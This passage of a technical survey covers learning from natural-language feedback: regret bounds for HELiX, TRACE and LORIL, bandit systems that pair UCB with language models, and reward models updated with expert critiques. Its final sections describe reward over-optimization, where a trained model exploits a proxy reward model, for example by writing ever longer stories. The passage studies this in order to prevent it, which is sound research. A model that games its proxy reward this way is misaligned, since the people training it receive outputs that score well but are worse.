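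Useful feedback isn't always discriminative. A message that names the best action may contain nothing about how bad the others are.

### HELiX

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, eliminates hypotheses and acts on the survivors:

1. Start with every hypothesis and take a random action.
2. Read the message and update each hypothesis's average loss. Discard any hypothesis whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a set margin.
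3. Check whether some action is best under all the surviving hypotheses. If so, take it.
4. If there is no such action, find the surviving hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that is best under it.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 uses the same optimism as UCB. Either the learner earns the reward that the hypothesis predicts, or the messages that follow should provide evidence against the hypothesis. Step 3 stops the learner from exploring once it knows which action to take, even if it doesn't yet know what the other actions are worth. Once all the remaining hypotheses have the same best action, this stays true because later steps only remove hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is among them, the learner incurs no further regret.

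Leaving out constants and logarithms of $T$, HELiX's regret is at most

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}},$$

where $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The proof first shows that regret is at most about $\sqrt{\dim_{TE}\,\beta\,T}$, where $\beta$ is the margin for discarding hypotheses, measured in total loss. The margin must be wide enough that bad luck won't eliminate the truth. If all the learner knows about the loss is that it lies between 0 and 1, chance differences in total loss can reach about $\sqrt T$, and setting $\beta$ to that size gives $T^{3/4}$.

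Xu and colleagues prove that the rate improves to $\sqrt T$ for a more structured loss, namely a squared loss like the better coin verifier's, where the expected reward is the average of a known function of the action and message. The margin can then stay almost constant as $T$ grows. Halving the average regret per step takes about four times as many steps at the $\sqrt T$ rate and 16 times as many at the $T^{3/4}$ rate. So if little is known about the verifier, a learner with very informative text can have a weaker guarantee than ordinary bandit methods have with rewards.

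The bound is also loose. In the five-step solution, when feedback identifies the first error, a careful learner makes at most 45 mistakes. But $\sqrt{50}\,T^{3/4}$ doesn't drop below $T$, the regret of a learner that is always wrong, until after 2,500 attempts. The bound is more useful for comparing kinds of feedback than for predicting regret in a particular task.

### Battleship and Minesweeper

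No program can list every hypothesis that can be written in English, so the practical version of HELiX asks a language model for a few. On each turn, the model proposes three hypotheses that fit the game so far, with an action for each. It then scores all three actions under all three hypotheses. If one action scores highest under every hypothesis, the program takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score.

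Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on two games, each lasting up to 20 turns. In Battleship, the model fires at squares to sink three hidden ships, and in Minesweeper it uncovers squares while avoiding mines. The model saw the updated board and messages such as "hit", but not the scores the researchers used to judge it. The baseline was ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons to one idea and acts on it.

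HELiX earned more total reward than the baseline in both games, and the lead was large in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters more. It also beat a version without the consensus check. A variant that compared each action's score with the scores of random actions did better still. This comparison favours hypotheses that make some actions look clearly better than others.

HELiX used about four times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) as the baseline, and the researchers didn't give the baseline the same token limit. But extra computing doesn't explain why the consensus check helped, because the version without it used even more tokens and earned less reward. The tests didn't include a learner that saw only rewards, so they don't measure how much the text helped.

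The link to the theory is fairly loose. The model tends to score the action it proposed for each hypothesis near the maximum, so the optimistic step can easily end in a tie. The basic version breaks ties in favour of whatever the model wrote first, which may not explore much. In one published example, the model considers where a two-cell ship might be and scores the matching shot 1.0, although the game as described has only ships of three, four and five cells.

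The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96% of steps. The theory assumes it is there at every step, but a miss matters less in the practical version because the model proposes new hypotheses each turn. HELiX leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves a regret guarantee for a form of self-distillation, a method that does update the weights.

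### Easy problems with an infinite dimension

A large transfer eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues give an example in which feedback always names the best action, while the other actions could be worth anything. The dimension is infinite because the learner never finds out what those other actions are worth, yet the learner can choose perfectly after one message. The consensus check lets HELiX do this. In the five-step example, a demonstration gave a small dimension only because there was one right answer and everything else was worth 0.

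The coin game with the simple verifier is another such case. The learner can never tell 0.1 from 0.5, and the rewards for calling tails under these two hypotheses differ by 0.4, so the dimension is infinite for any tolerance below 0.4. But calling tails is at least as good as calling heads under all three hypotheses, so HELiX calls tails from the second toss onwards and has no further regret.

The measure reflects how hard the rewards are to learn, but a learner can sometimes act well without knowing them. Nobody has yet derived a lower bound on regret from it. Xu and colleagues suggest another measure, based on how much information the feedback carries about the best action, similar to the entropy argument for Thompson sampling.

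### When the learner misreads the feedback

The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates, that the reward mapping is correct, and that errors in the feedback and its interpretation average out. A verifier that occasionally misreads "third step" as "second step" may do no lasting harm, but one that always does so penalizes the true hypothesis until HELiX permanently discards it. The remaining hypotheses can then all lead to the same wrong answer, which the learner will keep repeating.

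Smaller errors also add up. If the true hypothesis can have an average loss up to $\Delta$ above the minimum, the regret bound gains a term that grows like $\sqrt\Delta$ per step. If the reward mapping can be off by up to $\delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\delta$ per step. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.01 in the reward mapping adds about 20 to the bound from the exploration steps alone, while the same error in the verifier adds roughly 100, ignoring constant factors. Tayal and colleagues propose treating critics as sources with a bounded error rate, which benchmarks could estimate. Measuring average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the theory tolerates random errors much better than systematic ones.

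In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) deal with misreading by testing each interpretation before relying on it. They treat what the user wants as a set of hidden requirements. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", the algorithm, TRACE, recommends several films from the 1990s. It adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it.

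One version of TRACE uses replies only to reject requirements and picks new candidates at random. The number of tests it needs grows roughly with the number of candidates $H$. The other version also extracts requirements from the replies. The number of tests it needs grows with $K/p$, where $K$ is the number of true requirements and $p$ is the chance that an informative reply yields a true requirement that is still missing. The second result holds only if every wrong candidate is incompatible with what the user wants, as "1980s" is with "1990s".

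The constants in the formulas matter for small problems. With three requirements, 60 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, they allow 288 tests for random search and 473 for extraction, even if extraction always works. In simulations of the code-breaking game Mastermind with these numbers, random search used 51 tests on average and succeeded 74% of the time, while extraction used 18 and succeeded 99% of the time.

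To measure the harm from misreading, the researchers deliberately corrupted the requirements extracted in a film recommendation task.

| Share of readings corrupted | TRACE's success | Success when accepting readings at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The part of the program that detects contradictions stayed reliable throughout this test. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a language model in the version without extraction, the share of runs that ever found an acceptable film fell from 57% to 21%. Testing helps only if the learner can recognize a failed test. TRACE is designed to find a good final answer, without counting the poor recommendations it makes along the way, so these results concern sample efficiency more than regret.

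HELiX also assumes that a model can find the best action once it has the right hypothesis. A travel-planning test of TRACE bears on this assumption. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the plans, TRACE identified all the traveller's stated requirements in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, TRACE identified all the requirements in 86% of cases, and 90% of the final plans passed.

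### Saying which instruction a response would have fitted

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, had already proved regret bounds for a different kind of text feedback. For example, a robot is told to go to the kitchen and ends up in the bedroom. The teacher responds with the instruction that the robot's route would have fitted, "go to the bedroom", and doesn't correct or score the route. Someone with no knowledge of robotics can do this easily.

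In each round, the learner gets an instruction $x_t$ in a situation $s_t$ and gives a response $y_t$. The hidden reward is the probability that the teacher would describe this response with the original instruction, so regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_y P(x_t\mid y,s_t)-P(x_t\mid y_t,s_t)\Big).$$

The learner could get a pass-or-fail signal with the right average by checking whether the teacher's words match the instruction. Words that don't match are still useful because they show what else the response is good for.

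Without further assumptions, though, a learner given this text can still have high regret when there are many possible responses. Misra and colleagues prove that with $K$ responses and $T$ rounds, any algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in at least one problem. Their hard case has two instructions, A and B. The teacher labels nearly every response A or B with equal probability, but labels one special response A slightly more often. The learner should give the special response when asked for A and any other when asked for B. A label for one response carries no information about the rest, so the learner has to try them all many times. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the theorem gives a regret of at least 125 with a probability of at least 9%. A robot choosing a route through a house would have far more than 100 possible responses.

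The bound improves if responses share features. Misra and colleagues assume that

$$P(x\mid y,s)=f^*(x)^\top g^*(y,s),$$

where $f^*$ and $g^*$ each return a list of $d$ numbers. This is a low-rank model, which means that a few features explain how the teacher labels everything. The learner knows $g^*$, which describes the responses, and has to learn $f^*$, which describes the instructions. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates $f^*$ from the labels so far. It then applies UCB to the estimated probabilities, with a larger bonus for responses whose features it has seen less of.

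LORIL's regret is of order $\sqrt{T d\log|\mathcal F|}$, up to further logarithms, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates for $f^*$. The bound no longer depends on the number of responses, because a label for one route now gives information about every route with similar features. The rate in $T$ is also better than HELiX's general one, but LORIL needs much stronger assumptions, including that $g^*$ is known. The problem becomes substantially harder when it isn't.

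In a synthetic task that met the assumptions, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. It had 4.8% less in a task of choosing the image that fits an instruction, where the low-rank assumption fails and the program had to learn the image features. The comparison methods used the same labels but explored less effectively, so these figures measure the benefit of better exploration, not of language. The researchers ran each method only three times on the first task and five times on the second, and they say the tasks were not designed to make exploration difficult.

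### Recovering only a reward

An earlier approach, interaction-grounded learning, treats feedback as a signal with a reward hidden in it. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, had in mind a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's nerve signals, or a speaker that learns how its owner sounds when annoyed. The learner trains a decoder $\psi$, which turns each signal into an estimated reward, together with a policy $\pi$. It looks for the pair whose decoded reward is furthest above that of random actions. Under their assumptions, this difference equals

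$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\,\Delta\psi,$$

where $V$ is the true average reward and $\Delta\psi$ is how much higher the decoder's output is, on average, after a success than after a failure.

A decoder that mistakes pleasure for annoyance and annoyance for pleasure makes $\Delta\psi$ negative, but the product is positive again if the policy is also worse than random. The assumption that random actions usually fail rules this out, because a policy then can't do much worse than random. The method can't work with two options if one is always right, since a random choice then succeeds half the time.

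Regret is bounded by a term of order $T^{2/3}$ plus the regret from an opening period of random actions. If there are ten options, only one is right, and the decoder is perfect, that period lasts about 310 rounds.

The proof also assumes that the signal depends only on whether the action succeeded. Ordinary speech often breaks this assumption because people mention what the learner did. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, allow the signal to depend on the action too, as long as the situation has no further effect on the signal. They also show that some assumption is necessary, because if the feedback merely repeats the situation and the action, two problems with opposite rewards produce identical feedback, and no algorithm can succeed in both.

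Even a perfect decoder discards everything in the message except the reward. In the five-step example, it would reduce "the third step is the first mistake" to a failure signal, and the learner would again have to search 100,000 codes.

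## Bandit trials in which a language model interprets or supplies the advice

Bandit algorithms explore well but can't process text, so several recent systems combine a standard one, such as UCB, with a language model. The bandit algorithm chooses the actions, and the language model either interprets what a user says or supplies advice from its own knowledge.

### A comment as a bonus

Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, describe a system that helps someone choose a language model for long-term use. In each round, two candidates answer the user's prompt, and the user picks the better answer and may add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". From the choices alone, CUPID estimates how much the user values each candidate and gives it a UCB score. A comment then changes the scores for the next round:

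1. A separate language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads the comment and a table of the candidates' prices, speeds and features. It marks each candidate 1 if it fits the comment and 0 if it doesn't.
2. CUPID takes the standard deviation of the current scores and multiplies it by 1.3. This is the bonus.
3. It adds the bonus to the score of every candidate marked 1.
4. It subtracts a penalty for price, which rises when spending runs ahead of the budget, and one for recent use. The two candidates with the highest totals meet in the next round.

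Suppose four candidates have the scores below and the user asks for something cheaper. The standard deviation is 0.34, so the bonus is 0.44. The example leaves out the two penalties.

| Candidate | Score before | Cheaper? | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| B | 0.80 | no | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | yes | 1.14 |
| D | 0.10 | yes | 0.54 |

The comment leads CUPID to pair A with C instead of B. D has done too badly for the bonus to get it selected. The comment doesn't affect CUPID's estimate of C's value, which can change only through the user's next choice.

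To see what comments add, Nguyen and colleagues ran CUPID with and without them on 25 OpenAI models. Language models played the users, choosing between candidates from their specifications, not their answers, and asking for one change at a time. There were four types of user with different hidden requirements, and five runs for each.

| Requirements | Suitable candidates | Rounds with comments | Rounds without | Cost with comments | Cost without |
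|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.6¢ | 6.0¢ |
| 7 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.5¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0¢ | 2.2¢ |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.3¢ | 5.8¢ |

Both versions found a suitable candidate every time. Comments cut the average number of rounds from 2.8 to 1.9 but raised the average cost from 4.5 to 5.6 cents, mostly because of the third type of user, though neither rounds nor cost is a measure of regret.

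The task was also too easy to test how well CUPID reads comments. Nguyen and colleagues tried six language models to read the comments from the first two types of user. Three of the models did not reliably follow the instructions or the user's constraints, yet CUPID still found a suitable candidate in every run.

In the human studies, 51 people used CUPID alongside a system modelled on LMArena, a site that ranks language models by public vote. They didn't know which system was which. At the end, each system nominated one candidate, and people rated both nominees from 1 to 5. On keeping to the budget, 59% rated CUPID's nominee higher and 12% rated it lower, as expected, because the other system ignored price. On quality, 43% rated CUPID's nominee higher and 33% rated it lower, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.50). People could comment in both systems and nobody used CUPID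 without comments, so these studies can't show whether comments helped.

### The cost of a misleading comment

Nguyen and colleagues also give a regret bound, which is easiest to follow if the learner picks one candidate per round. Write $\phi(a)$ for the bonus that candidate $a$ receives and $a^*$ for the best candidate. The margin

$$\kappa = \phi(a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*}\phi(a)$$

is the best candidate's bonus minus the largest bonus of any other. If every true value lies inside its confidence interval, the regret in that round is at most the width of the chosen candidate's interval minus $\kappa$ (or zero, if that is negative). The reason is that the learner picks the highest total. If it passes over the best candidate, the chosen one's upper limit must exceed the best one's true value by at least $\kappa$.

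A comment that favours the best candidate therefore lowers the bound, and one that favours a worse candidate raises it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that misleading language increases regret "only additively". This is correct for a single round, but a constant penalty in each round adds an amount to total regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The four candidates above show that the learner can actually incur this loss, and that it isn't just an artifact of a loose bound. Suppose their scores have settled at their true values, A is best for this user, and the same request for something cheaper arrives every round. C's total stays at 1.14, so the learner picks C every time and loses 0.3 per round, or 30 after 100 rounds and 300 after 1,000. The bonus doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates, because it depends on the spread of the scores, which stays wide if the candidates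 really differ.

The possible benefit is much smaller, because a helpful comment can at most cancel the width of the confidence interval. That width shrinks as the learner gathers evidence, so the total saving grows only about as fast as ordinary UCB regret. The margin $\kappa$ is also hard to make positive. If a comment fits the best candidate and one other, both get the same bonus and $\kappa$ is zero. "I need a cheap model" improves the bound only if it singles out the best candidate, although in practice it may still spare the user some bad comparisons.

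One remedy would be to divide the bonus by $\sqrt t$ in round $t$. The penalty in the bound would then total about 27 over 1,000 rounds instead of 440, and A would regain the lead in the third round of the example. The problem is less serious for CUPID's intended use, because its simulated trials lasted at most ten rounds and a user who sees poor answers can change the request. A person who keeps asking for cheaper models may also want them, in which case the comment isn't misleading.

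Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with bad comments. It chose among 37 candidate models, and its final pick was scored on a mathematics benchmark, scaled so that the best candidate gets 100. The comments were a request for a model that is bad at maths, the title of their paper, and the alphabet. CUPID averaged 79 across the three, compared with 59 for the LMArena method and 72 for a simple method that usually picks the current favourite. It scored 100 with the comment "Give me a good math model". Only the request for a bad model was misleading, and the average doesn't show how much harm it did. The test, with three runs of up to ten rounds, was also too short to reveal a loss that grows with time.

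### Comments and predictions as data

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) converts comments into evidence, whereas a bonus only pushes the learner towards an option. The system searches for the best settings, such as the thickness of a car's panels, when designs are expensive to test. In each round, a language model reads all the comments so far and compares up to 64 pairs of earlier results, judging which one in each pair the person would prefer. A standard optimizer then learns from these judgments as if they were noisy human choices.

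In ten simulated problems, one message per round could do as well as 8 to 16 direct comparisons. The advantage was greatest at the start and shrank as the other methods gathered data. When the language model proposed the settings itself, it sometimes started well but then hardly improved. The score was the best result found so far, so bad trials did not lower it. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the person and interpreted the comments, and the simulated person had a written description of the true preferences. Real comments would probably be less informative and harder to interpret.

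Pershin and colleagues remove the human adviser altogether and measure regret directly. After each round, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, predicts what each option the learner did not choose would have earned. The learner is LinUCB, a version of UCB that fits a linear reward formula to each option. It adds every prediction to its data as a pseudo-observation, which counts as a fraction $w$ of a real one. In the calibration-gated version,

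$$w = 0.3\,e^{-10E},$$

where $E$ is a running average of the squared error in the language model's predictions for the options that the learner did choose. If $E$ is 0.06, a prediction counts as about a sixth of an observation, and if $E$ is 0.3, it counts for almost nothing. The other versions use a constant weight of 0.1.

One test uses real data on mushrooms. The learner earns 5 points for eating an edible mushroom or leaving a poisonous one, loses 35 for eating a poisonous one, and earns nothing for leaving an edible one. In the other test, the learner recommends one of five news articles and earns a point if the user clicked it. With the generic prompt, the language model estimates the reward an option would have produced. With the specific prompt, used only for news, it is given the user's reading history and estimates how likely the user is to click each article.

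| Version | Mushroom regret | News regret |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 265 | 32 |
| Generic prompt | 295 | 35 |
| Generic prompt with mushroom features in its history | 365 | – |
| Specific prompt | – | 26 |
| Specific prompt, gated weight | – | 33 |

The specific prompt cut regret by 19%, but in both tests the generic prompt led to more regret than using no language model. In the news test, the generic prompt produced noncommittal predictions, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. In the mushroom test, its predictions for the same option switched between −35 and 5 from one round to the next. Pershin and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompt matters more than the rule for weighting the answers.

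This conclusion rests on one run of 100 rounds per version. Eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 to regret, which is more than the gap of 30 between the first two rows. The 19% reduction in regret on news amounts to six clicks. Only about 38% of rounds included an article that the user had clicked, so picking at random would give a regret of about 30. LinUCB alone had a regret of 32, which suggests that the language model was helping an algorithm that had learned almost nothing after 100 rounds. The test didn't include a version that simply picked the article the language model rated highest.

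The gated version's poor result is also hard to explain. Pershin and colleagues say that the gate suppressed useful predictions, with the weight falling below 0.02 by the end. But they also report that $E$ settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight between 0.13 and 0.18 under the formula. That is more than the constant 0.1 in the version that worked. Either the program did not follow the formula or the difference in results was due to chance.

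The gate also has the weakness that it checks predictions only for options the learner chooses, but applies predictions to the options it doesn't choose. Suppose the learner tries an option once in 100 rounds and the weight is 0.1. The other 99 rounds add predictions worth 9.9 observations, so the language model supplies about 91% of the evidence on that option. These predictions also shrink the option's exploration bonus. If they are too low, the learner underestimates the option with high confidence, as in the warm-start counterexample, and the gate may never detect the error.

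Earlier systems mostly used language models to give the bandit a head start. As Pershin and colleagues describe it, a 2024 method by Alamdari, Cao and Wilson has a language model generate simulated user preferences from written descriptions, and the bandit trains on these before it serves real users. LOLA, published the same year by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, treats predicted click rates as a fixed number of extra observations, and this number must be tuned in advance. Like MIN-UCB, it uses the lower of two scores, one with the extra observations and one without.

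*ParetoBandit* (2026) also chooses among language models, but it gets its head start from past data instead of words. It reports 9% to 37% less regret than starting without that data, although the smallest reduction could be due to chance. The gain came early, and long-run performance was as good without the head start.

In another design, the language model predicts every option's reward and UCB handles only the exploration. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, ask a model the same question several times and score each option by the average of the answers plus their spread. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, in a simulated film recommender. When rewards depended on features of the text, the best version had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When rewards were a linear function of numbers, LinUCB had the lowest regret. In separate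 tests, which included sorting bank customers' messages by topic, ordinary bandits that received the text as a list of numbers were at least as accurate as the language models and far cheaper to run.

Keeping the language model's judgements out of the bandit's data can also help. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a personal assistant lets the model influence its choices through a separate channel. This method had the lowest cumulative regret of those compared, and the bandit's beliefs stayed close to those of a bandit working alone.

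### When the language model is the learner

A simpler approach is to give the language model the history of actions and rewards and ask it what to do next. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with three sizes of Gemma 2, a model family from 2024. The model had 50 presses to find the best of several coloured buttons.

With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average, even when they reasoned step by step, and the smallest tried 40%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept choosing the best one they had seen. Their regret stayed well above UCB's. With 20 buttons, the larger models had less regret than UCB, but UCB starts by trying every button once, which uses up 20 of the 50 presses. A longer run would give UCB time to benefit from what it learned.

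The largest model usually failed to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

When the models had to try every button once before choosing freely, the largest one nearly matched UCB. It could use information well enough but didn't gather enough of it on its own, which is a good reason to leave exploration to a standard algorithm. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the smallest model tried more buttons and had less regret. An extra reward for trying new buttons during training raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. Training it to imitate UCB brought its regret close to UCB's.

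Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) show in *Semantic Bandits* that not all language models choose greedily. They tested three later models on a choice between three options with fixed rewards. They varied only the options' names, which were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading condition, the best option was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". The table gives regret in the clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

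| Learner | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Gemini explored about as well as UCB in most conditions, and Qwen did too when the option names meant nothing. But a misleading name could make Qwen and OLMo choose almost as badly as possible, even though trying each option once would have shown which was best. Gemini was vulnerable to misleading names when interpreting them required some knowledge of clothes and climate. In that case, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Each figure for a language model averages only ten runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is also a lightweight model, so larger current models may well explore better than any of these.

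Qwen and OLMo also explored far more when rewards were negative, even though subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change which option is best. UCB doesn't take names as input, so they can neither raise nor lower its regret. Austin and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that names might mislead, which usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

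## Reward models trained on expert critiques

In most of the bandit trials, the learner saw a reward after every choice. No such reward is available for a short story or a research plan, because no program can check one and the few people who can judge it well don't have time to grade the tens of thousands of attempts that training a language model can take. The usual solution is a proxy reward model, which stands in for the expert's judgement during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ask whether a limited number of written critiques can keep such a proxy accurate enough to train on.

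### Over-optimization

Training against a proxy rewards whatever the proxy scores highly, including outputs it overrates. If the proxy slightly overrates long stories, the model learns to write longer and longer ones. Over-optimization is the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy's score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxies learned from those labels. When the researchers then trained a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

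$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. A model that drifts 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point has therefore lost everything it gained.

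More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as long as the model is allowed to drift far enough to use them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so it leaves out the main benefit of a critique, which is a reason that also applies to other answers. It also assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, which excludes fresh feedback on a model that is already improving.

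### The training loop

Ye and Benton's method uses both critiques and fresh feedback:

1. Train the model with GRPO on the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when the expert's score starts to fall.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of what the model writes now.
4. Update the proxy with them, and go back to the first step.

In one version of the method, the expert checks 100 attempts every 50 training steps, because over-optimization proved difficult to reverse. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found the same problem in a similar loop that collected preferences instead of critiques. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but was still present after four rounds, and models that continued training from an over-optimized version often failed to recover.

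Ye and Benton tried the loop on two tasks, using language models in place of human experts. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert model wrote a long critique of each attempt and then scored the attempt from 0 to 100. The proxy was another copy of the model being trained.

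The main measure is performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score from direct training} - \text{score before training}}.$$

"Direct training" means training on the expert's own scores throughout. This took around 100,000 scores, which would be impractical to collect from people. Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering half the gap means gaining about 20 points for stories or 9 for plans. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits this measure of the gap recovered to Burns and colleagues, who set zero at the weak supervisor's own performance. Ye and Benton set zero at the untrained model's performance, so even a proxy given no critiques can recover some of the gap. That proxy recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans.

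The 100% mark is somewhat arbitrary. Direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut it off.

### Critiques in the proxy's prompt

The easiest way to update a language model that grades as a proxy for an expert is to change its instructions. In the main version, the expert model reads ten attempts along with its own critiques and the proxy's, then writes a rubric, a detailed scoring guide for the proxy. For stories, Ye and Benton produce 20 candidate rubrics, test them on 800 expert-graded stories and average the scores from the best three. Most of the expert's effort therefore goes into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization, and very little into the critiques that the rubrics draw on.

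The test compares advantages, which are scores minus the average for the same prompt. Suppose GRPO changes the probability of each story in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, $A_{\text{pr}}$. The expert's average score then changes by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $A_{\text{exp}}$ is the advantage under the expert. Say the expert's advantages for four stories are +15, +5, −5 and −15, and the proxy's are +10, −10, +10 and −10. The products average +50, so a small step should help, even though the proxy has the middle two stories the wrong way round.

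Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, or about 14 points, using roughly 3,000 expert samples. They also recovered about 35% for plans, no better than the 39% from the proxy with its original prompt. Showing the proxy five complete examples of expert grading mostly failed. Using a separate set of examples for each story topic recovered 35% with about 5,000 samples, but the same approach did not help with plans.

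The stories hardly improved after the first of four rubric updates. Once training had exploited one version of the proxy, a new rubric generally couldn't restore the proxy's original level of agreement with the expert. With the later rubrics, the proxy also gave most stories nearly full marks. When every story in a GRPO group scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Ye and Benton think the proxy's judgement gets harder and harder to correct through its prompt alone.

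The expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. The formula above applies only to one small step and to the stories the model currently writes. It usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was dropping, possibly because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

To make the best use of scarce expert time, Ye and Benton tried selecting the stories on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither method gave better agreement than picking at random, before or after training. Two rubrics written from the same stories differed more than the averages for the selection methods did, so chance variation between rubrics mattered more than the choice of stories. Selecting by disagreement also wouldn't have saved much expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool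 first. These tests covered only prompts, and selection might matter more when critiques change the proxy's weights.

### Fine-tuning the proxy

The other version of the method trains the proxy to reproduce the expert's critique, reasoning about the score, and score. It starts with critiques of the untrained model's work and adds new ones at fixed intervals. A small first batch reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert, so the method needs thousands of critiques before training can begin.

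For stories, the smallest version used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each update. Between updates the proxy graded about 32,000 stories, so the expert read roughly one story for every 21 the proxy graded. The largest version used 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 at each update.

| How the critiques reached the proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
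| No critiques | 8% | 39% |
| In its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer samples | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The multiples compare each method with the full direct run, which recovered the whole gap. Direct training presumably passed 35% of the gap long before it finished, so the 50-fold figure overstates the saving at equal quality. The threefold and tenfold figures don't have this problem, because the methods they compare reach the same final quality.

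Fresh critiques clearly mattered when Ye and Benton retrained the story model from the beginning with proxies from different rounds. The second and third proxies could recover the full gap, but the first, which was trained only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, could not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well at the start, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps, when the stories had changed.

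These figures measure sample efficiency, not regret. They also reflect an expert's time only roughly. A detailed critique takes much longer to write than a number, so collecting a third as many samples could easily take at least as many hours.

### Full critiques against scores alone

For comparison, Ye and Benton gave the story proxy an extra output and trained it to predict the expert's score directly, without the critiques. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed, with over-optimization starting within 200 steps in every round. The proxy trained on full critiques received updates only every 800 steps and still recovered the whole gap.

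A likely reason is that very different stories can get the same score. One might get 60 because its dialogue is full of clichés, and another because its plot makes no sense. A proxy trained only on the scores has no information about which fault lowered them, so it may rely on a feature that happens to correlate with low scores, which works for a while. Once the story model learns to avoid that feature without fixing the real fault, the proxy's scores are no longer a reliable measure of quality.

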